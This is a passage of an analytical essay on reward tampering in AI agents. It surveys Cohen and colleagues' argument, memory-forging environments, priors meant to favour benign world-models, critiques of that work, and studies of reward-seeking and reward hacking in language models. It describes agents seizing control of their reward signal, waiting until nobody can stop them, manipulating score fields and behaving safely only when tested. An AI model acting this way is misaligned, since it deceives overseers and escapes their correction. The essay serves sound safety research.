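If someone changes every record of door B from 0.5 to 1, a learner that predicts from stored records will expect a reward of 1 and choose door B too often. But it won't foresee the change and has no reason to cause it, because its records contain nothing about how records change. An agent with ν† can foresee the change and plan for it. A more detailed simulation makes that agent more dangerous, because it helps the agent find a message that gets the records changed.

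### Does reward refer to the world or to the signal?

The same ambiguity arises without a sealed room. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People may send it a large reward because something in the world pleased them. The agent may conclude instead that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

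The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent could test which of the two determines its reward by holding up paper with a different number in front of the camera. It would receive the number on the paper, which would refute the idea that reward always equals the number on the box.

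No such test could favour the other explanation, because the agent learns its reward only through the camera. The evidence cannot distinguish the two explanations until somebody interferes with the signal, and then it favours the signal. The same is true of ν\* and ν† if the agent learns from the rewards in its computer's memory. If someone changed a stored 0.7 to 1, the agent's history would then contain a 1, as ν† predicted.

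An agent needs further reasons to carry out the test and act on the result. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so recognises when information is worth having.
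3. It doesn't start out regarding the intended explanation as vastly more plausible than the one about the signal.
4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would probably give it lasting control of the signal.
6. It would probably beat people in a contest for that control if winning is possible.

The second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, and control of the signal would earn 1 per step if reward really follows the signal. A test costs one step's reward and, if it succeeds, shows the agent how to take control. If the agent gives the signal explanation a probability of p and cares about the next T steps, the test is worthwhile when

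0.4p(T − 1) > 0.6

At p = 0.5, the agent should run the test if it cares about more than four steps. This threshold rises to 151 steps at p = 0.01 and to about 1.5 billion steps if p is one in a billion. An agent that cares only about its next reward should never run the test.

Cohen himself gives exceptions to these three assumptions. The third fails for a chess program, which would probably find it far simpler to suppose that winning brings reward than that it is on a planet where a computer evaluates its games. The fourth fails for agents that look only a few steps ahead, since a test uses up much of the time they care about. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

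The argument needs the fifth and sixth assumptions to get from interference to catastrophe. An agent that simply changed a memory cell would risk being noticed and switched off, and so losing future reward. It would do better to wait until nobody could stop it. Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that it would then use all the energy it could obtain to protect its signal, because more energy can always reduce the remaining risk a little further. This part of the argument is much less certain than the ambiguity, which follows from how the agent receives its reward, because catastrophe depends on how much power an agent could gain and how well people could resist it.

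The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile, and that glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the argument to computer memory. An agent that never had a chance to tamper with its reward in training might later learn enough about computers to notice that every past success wrote a high value to a certain memory location. It could then conclude that it had only ever needed to change that location.

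The paper compares this agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish and grows strong enough to take the fish from its trainer. It calls the assumptions of the 2022 argument "mild", which seems too strong because Cohen gives exceptions to three of them. It cites a 2024 study as evidence that the behaviour is possible. In that study, leading AI models showed weak forms of reward tampering in scenarios the researchers set up.

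### When the environment alters the agent's memory

Changes to the memory can also mislead an agent that doesn't plan to cause them. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents with unlimited computing power whose memory is part of the environment. After each action, the agent receives its entire history of actions and observations from the environment, which may have altered it.

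A learner can sometimes detect a forged record by checking whether it would have made the recorded choices given the recorded rewards. Suppose it always repeats a choice that brought a reward and switches after one that didn't. It chose door A, got nothing, and then chose door B. If someone changes the first outcome to a reward, the record shows a switch after a reward, which the learner would never have made, so it can tell the record is false. But if someone changes only the latest outcome, the learner has no later choice to check.

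An environment can use this gap repeatedly by letting the agent act for ten steps, deleting the last five from the record and changing the final remaining observation. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring proved that the number of such changes can grow in proportion to elapsed time without the agent being able to prove that any of them occurred.

With a reliable clock, the agent could tell that steps were missing, but the environment could still replace its history with a false one of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that the environment can fool a reward-maximising agent in this way any number of times. In some environments, such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable, so the environment can switch between two false histories that both fit the agent's policy. They argue similarly that an agent that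 always seeks new knowledge can be fooled only a limited number of times, because its actions remain unpredictable.

Random choices can help even when the agent can't detect the changes. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment gives it the same memory after every unrewarded step. From the third step on, the environment gives a reward of 1 only if the action differs from the one taken at the second step. An agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way will keep repeating that action and never get a reward, while an agent that tosses a coin gets a reward on half of its steps.

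An agent that knows its memory may be false has to infer which environment produced its current memory. It can't rely on its record of past actions, and it may not know how many steps it has taken. Orseau and Ring propose averaging over all the action sequences it could have taken. Suppose the memory contains ten 1s. One possible environment records the agent's actions, each of which is 0 or 1, and another writes a 1 at every step whatever the agent does. Only one of the 1,024 possible action sequences would produce ten 1s in the first environment, while all of them would in the second. If the two environments were equally likely to begin with, the second is now 1,024 times as likely as the first, and the agent should conclude that its memory probably contains no information about what it did.

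The calculation also has to give less weight to later times, because the agent could be at any of infinitely many steps. Orseau and Ring don't find a single correct way to choose those weights, and suggest there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memories.

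## Can experience or a prior rule out such a prediction?

As long as nobody changes the stored rewards, ν\* and ν† predict everything the agent sees equally well, so experience leaves their relative probability unchanged. If ν† starts out more probable than ν\*, it stays more probable, and the agent plans with it.

Designers could create experience that separates the two models. For example, they could change one stored reward in ten at random during the year after an episode, while still showing the agent the reward that the operator entered. ν† would predict some wrong numbers and lose probability. But a world-model that outputs the number in an untouched backup copy would keep its probability, and so would one that ignores the designers' changes but includes changes caused by the agent's messages. Each test rules out only the models that mispredict its result. Designers could instead choose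 the starting probabilities, called the prior, so that ν† starts with a much lower probability than the other model.

### An operator who may forget

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tried to rule out such a prediction by making memory-based world-models slower than benign ones. After leaving the sealed room, the operator passes through an antechamber, where a random draw determines whether they forget the episode. An operator who has forgotten the agent's messages can't act on them, so the draw may affect what happens over the following year.

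ν\* outputs its rewards during the episode and only afterwards works out what happens outside, which it needs to know to predict later episodes. By then it has the result of the draw, so it simulates only the year that follows from it. ν† has to output each reward before the episode ends, and that reward is the number the memory will hold a year later. It therefore has to simulate the year before the draw takes place, which means guessing whether the operator will forget. If the guess is right, it can use the same simulation afterwards. If the guess is wrong, it has to simulate the other year as well.

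Suppose the operator forgets with probability p. Let c₁ be the computation wasted if ν† assumes that the operator will remember and the operator forgets, and c₂ the computation wasted in the opposite case. If ν† assumes "remembers" with probability q, the expected waste per episode is

q × c₁p + (1 − q) × c₂(1 − p) ≥ min{c₁p, c₂(1 − p)}

The left side is a weighted average of c₁p and c₂(1 − p), so it can't be less than the smaller of them. Simulating both years in advance doesn't help, because one of them is always wasted. With p = 0.5 and c₁ = c₂ = 1, the expected delay is 0.5 units per episode whatever ν† guesses, or 500 units over 1,000 episodes. If the operator forgot only 1 per cent of the time, ν† could always guess "remembers", and the expected delay would be 0.01 units per episode.

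The prior lowers a program's probability for this delay. It gives each program a computation budget of ℓ per episode and multiplies the program's starting probability by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program that exhausts its budget halts and stops predicting correctly. Suppose ν\* needs 10 units per episode and ν† needs 10.5 on average. With a budget of 10, ν† eventually halts, and the agent's experience then rules it out. With a budget of 11, ν† can keep running, but its starting probability is multiplied by an extra factor of β. If β is 0.01 and the two models are otherwise equally probable, ν\* starts out 100 times as probable as ν†, and experience never changes that ratio. If ν† had another advantage in the prior, such as a simpler program, β would have to be smaller to offset it.

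This penalty applied to running a program but not to the computation needed to construct it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out this loophole in the discussion of Cohen's online post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). A short program could compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and store them in a lookup table. Christiano assumed that simulating the real physics of an episode takes at least 10¹⁵ steps. Even with β = 0.999, that would divide the intended model's probability by about e to the power of 10¹². The lookup table avoids nearly all of this penalty and makes the program only slightly more complicated. Christiano estimated that the speed penalty would have no effect until N exceeded a busy-beaver number, a value of a function that grows faster than any computable function. Cohen first changed how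 the prior measured a program's simplicity, and later dropped the speed penalty.

### A penalty on memory used during the episode

In the version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2020, each world-model is a program with two work areas and no antechamber. One area has ℓ cells, and the program can use it at any time. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes, when it can't output rewards. The prior multiplies the program's probability by β^ℓ, so it penalises only the space that the program needs during an episode.

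ν\* can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends, because nothing that happens there can affect the room while the door is shut. ν† needs to know what the memory will hold a year later before it can output a reward, so it has to fit the relevant part of the outside world into the small work area. If ν\* needs 1,000 cells, ν† needs 1,020 and β is 0.5, the extra 20 cells make ν† about a million times less probable at the start. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also count the program's internal states, because doubling the number of states gives a program as much extra storage as one more cell.

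The safety proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption. Let μ be a world-model whose predictions are perfect no matter what the agent does. The assumption is that any model that isn't benign needs more space than μ if, under the agent's policy, the probabilities it gives to all future events are correct to within some small number ε.

Given this assumption, the probability that the agent's most probable world-model is benign from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof has three steps:

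1. The most probable model's predictions under the agent's own policy eventually come within ε of the truth.
2. Suppose μ starts out more than c times as probable as all the models that need more space, taken together. The chance that those models keep returning to first place forever is then at most 1/c. A smaller β makes c larger.
3. With probability at least 1 − 1/c, the most probable model is therefore eventually accurate and needs no more space than μ. By the assumption, such a model is benign.

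For c = 1,000, the probability that the agent ends up with a benign model is at least 99.9 per cent. But nobody knows how much space μ needs or how small β has to be.

A very small β also slows learning. Suppose a good model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one. At β = 0.01, the good model starts out 10²⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the crude one. Even if each episode's results are twice as likely under the good model, it takes about 6,644 episodes to catch up. The theorem doesn't guarantee safe behaviour during that time.

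Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the agent to be safe earlier. It should soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, especially if its human mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. But ν† also predicts zeros after the door opens, unless somebody later changes them, so only the agent's ignorance of the outside world protects against ν†, and that ignorance decreases as the agent learns.

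The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest layer as a measure of memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a measure of the environment's size. Larger environments generally went with wider networks:

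| Task | Variables in the state | Width of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker Hardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The two walkers have the same number of variables, but one network is four times as wide as the other, so difficulty or the programmers' habits clearly affect width too. These networks also choose actions, and needn't contain a model of the environment. Cohen and colleagues say the data don't settle the question. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing the room with the room plus the world outside.

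### Would a misleading model be found out anyway?

Christiano also questioned whether the proof needed the amnesia. If ν† leads the agent to do something that ν\* would not, the two models usually predict different rewards, and the agent finds out which was right. Suppose ν† starts out 1,000 times as probable as ν\* and leads the agent to plead with the operator to change the stored rewards. The operator responds with a low reward. ν\* had given that reward a probability of 0.9, and ν† had given it 0.1. Each such plea multiplies the probability of ν\* relative to ν† by nine, so ν\* is the more probable model after four pleas. A wrong model can therefore mislead the agent only a finite number of times.

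Cohen replied that this relies on trial and error with unsafe actions. One attempt might cause lasting harm, so Cohen wanted a proof in which the agent comes to make harmless predictions about dangerous actions without trying them. Christiano doubted that the proof achieved this. Many other things could cause the same trouble as the computer's memory, and Christiano thought the theorem covered them only once the agent had had enough time to find out.

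Christiano's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem, since ν† could remain the most probable model forever if its plans happened to be harmless. But as Christiano pointed out, the theorem's first step holds only after the agent's predictions have become accurate, and an inaccurate model could lead the agent to do harm before then. Cohen couldn't think of a dangerous model that would plausibly be the most probable during that period, but gave this little weight because it had taken months to notice ν†.

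### When an innocent model also simulates the future

Several commenters on Cohen's post questioned the amnesia argument's assumption that simulating the wrong year wastes computation. An operator deciding on a reward may think about what will happen after they leave the room, so a model that predicts the operator has to predict those thoughts. Cohen gave David Krueger a prize for pointing out that a memory-based world-model could reuse that computation when it simulates the real future.

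If half of the work on the wrong year were reusable, the expected delay in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 units, which is still enough to penalise ν†. The argument fails only if none of that work is wasted. Cohen thought this unlikely, because the operator won't imagine every outside event that affects later episodes. But Cohen couldn't prove that the fastest simulation of one future never involves simulating an incompatible one. One commenter suggested that it would in a world with a repeating structure.

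The space penalty has a similar problem. If an accurate model of the operator must track outside events during the episode, ν\* also needs space for them, and the gap between the two models shrinks. The assumption requires only a small gap, but it has to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign.

Some of those models don't involve computer memory. In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggested that a short program could simulate an alien civilisation that predicts the agent's observations accurately until a false prediction serves its purposes. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such models would dominate under the original prior.

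### Does reward become the goal?

Cohen's agent tries to maximise predicted reward because its algorithm is a search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Developers don't write such a search into a language model. They adjust its weights after each batch of rewarded answers, and it isn't obvious that the resulting model predicts its reward at all.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a policy but need not become the policy's goal. Turner's example is a robot that receives reward for picking up rubbish. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may therefore learn to seek rubbish while being indifferent to the reward itself.

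The update used in simple policy-gradient training shows how this is possible:

θ ← θ + ηG ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) is the probability of the action taken, G is the return and η is the step size. Suppose a policy consists of two equal scores, one for pushing a lever and one for pulling it, so the agent does each half the time. The agent pushes and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.4, the score for pushing rises by 0.2 and the score for pulling falls by 0.2, which raises the probability of a push to 0.6. The reward determined the size of the change, but the policy still contains only two scores and no prediction of reward.

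Turner later restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. This excludes programs that plan by searching for high predicted reward, such as Cohen's agent. Critics think the exception covers the systems that matter most, since capable models reason and plan. They also point out that a learner without an explicit model can come to pursue a goal if it generalises well enough.

Another reply is that rewards are imperfect. Suppose an honest attempt at a task gets an average reward of 0.90, while an answer tailored to the person judging it gets 0.92. Training then slightly favours tailoring in every round, and a model that predicts the judge can tailor its answers across many tasks. However, a model that already values the task might avoid situations that reward something other than doing the task, much as people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to start craving them.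 This seems less likely to work if small differences between reward and the task are everywhere.

A model can also know about reward without wanting it. *Demand Characteristics* compares this with dopamine, which reinforces people's behaviour whether or not they understand the chemistry. *Physics of RL* defines a reward-seeker as a model that, in many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. Such a model does well in training, but whether training produces one also depends on the initial model.

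### Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and co-workers have proposed that an agent should evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. A plan then gains nothing by changing the function, because the agent scores the results with the old one. In the sealed room, the agent would score a plea by the conversation it expects to have, at 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, even if the operator would later change both records to 1. This works if designers can write down the function. If the agent has to learn the function from past rewards, it must again decide whether those rewards reflected the operator's judgement or the contents of the memory.

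Cohen and colleagues suggest a design with no reward, in which the agent tries to improve the operator's predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability, x, that it will happen. A log later records whether it did. The agent's score is log x if the event happens and log(1 − x) if it doesn't. If the agent expects an event with probability 0.9, its expected score is −0.33 when the operator enters 0.9, and −0.69 when the operator enters 0.5. The agent therefore benefits from giving the operator accurate information.

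The agent could also raise its score by falsifying the log, but the design prevents it from considering this. The agent predicts the log as a sequence that its actions can't influence, so no plan appears to change the log's contents. The room is still necessary because, outside it, the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something that makes better predictions.

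### Evidence from trained models

If several goals lead to the same actions, a model's ordinary behaviour can't show which one it is pursuing. OpenAI gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until somebody moved the coin.

Language models can learn to exploit the process that rewards them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it is doing so. Researchers had trained it to behave this way to test methods for detecting hidden objectives, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

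Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. A model that pursues the grader's judgement and one that pursues the intended goal act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one comparison, some documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and others described it as rewarding honesty. If the model pursued only the intended goal, the documents should have made little difference to its behaviour.

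The documents made a large difference late in training. The rate of the measured behaviour fell to 9 per cent when the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty, and the model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. At an earlier checkpoint, the rates under the two sets of documents were much closer, at 40 and 24 per cent. In tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average shift towards what the grader supposedly rewarded was 33 per cent in the original model and 86 per cent in a version trained to exploit faulty rewards.

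This is good evidence that the models' choices depended on what they believed about the grader and that training can increase this dependence, but it is weaker evidence about why. A model might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want, and a later checkpoint might just be better at acting on such hints. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* proposed that the tasks resemble schoolwork, which the model learned to associate with grades from human writing. If so, further training may have strengthened an existing association.

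The experiment also can't distinguish between several goals that involve pleasing the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour. A model that wants developers to deploy it, for instance, might try to get high scores because it expects them to choose the model that scores best. It would respond to the documents the same way as a model that wanted the reward itself.

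It is also unclear whether later training removes reward-seeking or only hides it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant called this the biggest open question, but thought the results already showed that later training had not completely undone the tendency. Another thought a model that openly chased reward in such a simple test was probably not trying to hide its goals, since developers can easily detect that behaviour and train against it. Such a test may therefore miss the models that are best at concealing their goals.

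None of this shows that a model predicts the stored reward in the way that ν† does. A model that follows the grader's preferences does what an agent with ν\* would do, because ν\* predicts the reward that the grader gives. The refund experiments have the same limitation, since the agents sought high ratings that customers really gave. To distinguish the two predictions, a test has to separate the grader's decision from the record of it.

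| What drives the model's behaviour | If it learns that the grader prefers something else | If it can raise its stored score after the grader has decided |
|---|---|---|
| The intended task | It keeps to the task | It leaves the score alone |
| The grader's judgement | It does what the grader prefers | It leaves the score alone |
| The stored score | It does what the grader prefers | It raises the score |
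| Reinforced habits, with no goal | It changes only if the new information triggers another habit | It raises the score only if similar actions brought reward in training |

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) comes closest to the last column. It describes four controlled environments with loopholes in how they scored language models. In one, models learned to manipulate a score field that they could change. In the others, they learned to claim too often that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, or to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, their normal performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so developers who looked only at performance would have missed it.

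But training had rewarded the models for changing the score field, so a policy that contained no prediction of reward would also learn to change it, for the same reason that the lever policy learned to push. Stronger evidence for a prediction like that of ν† would come from a model that had never received reward for altering a score, but altered one the first time it learned that it could.
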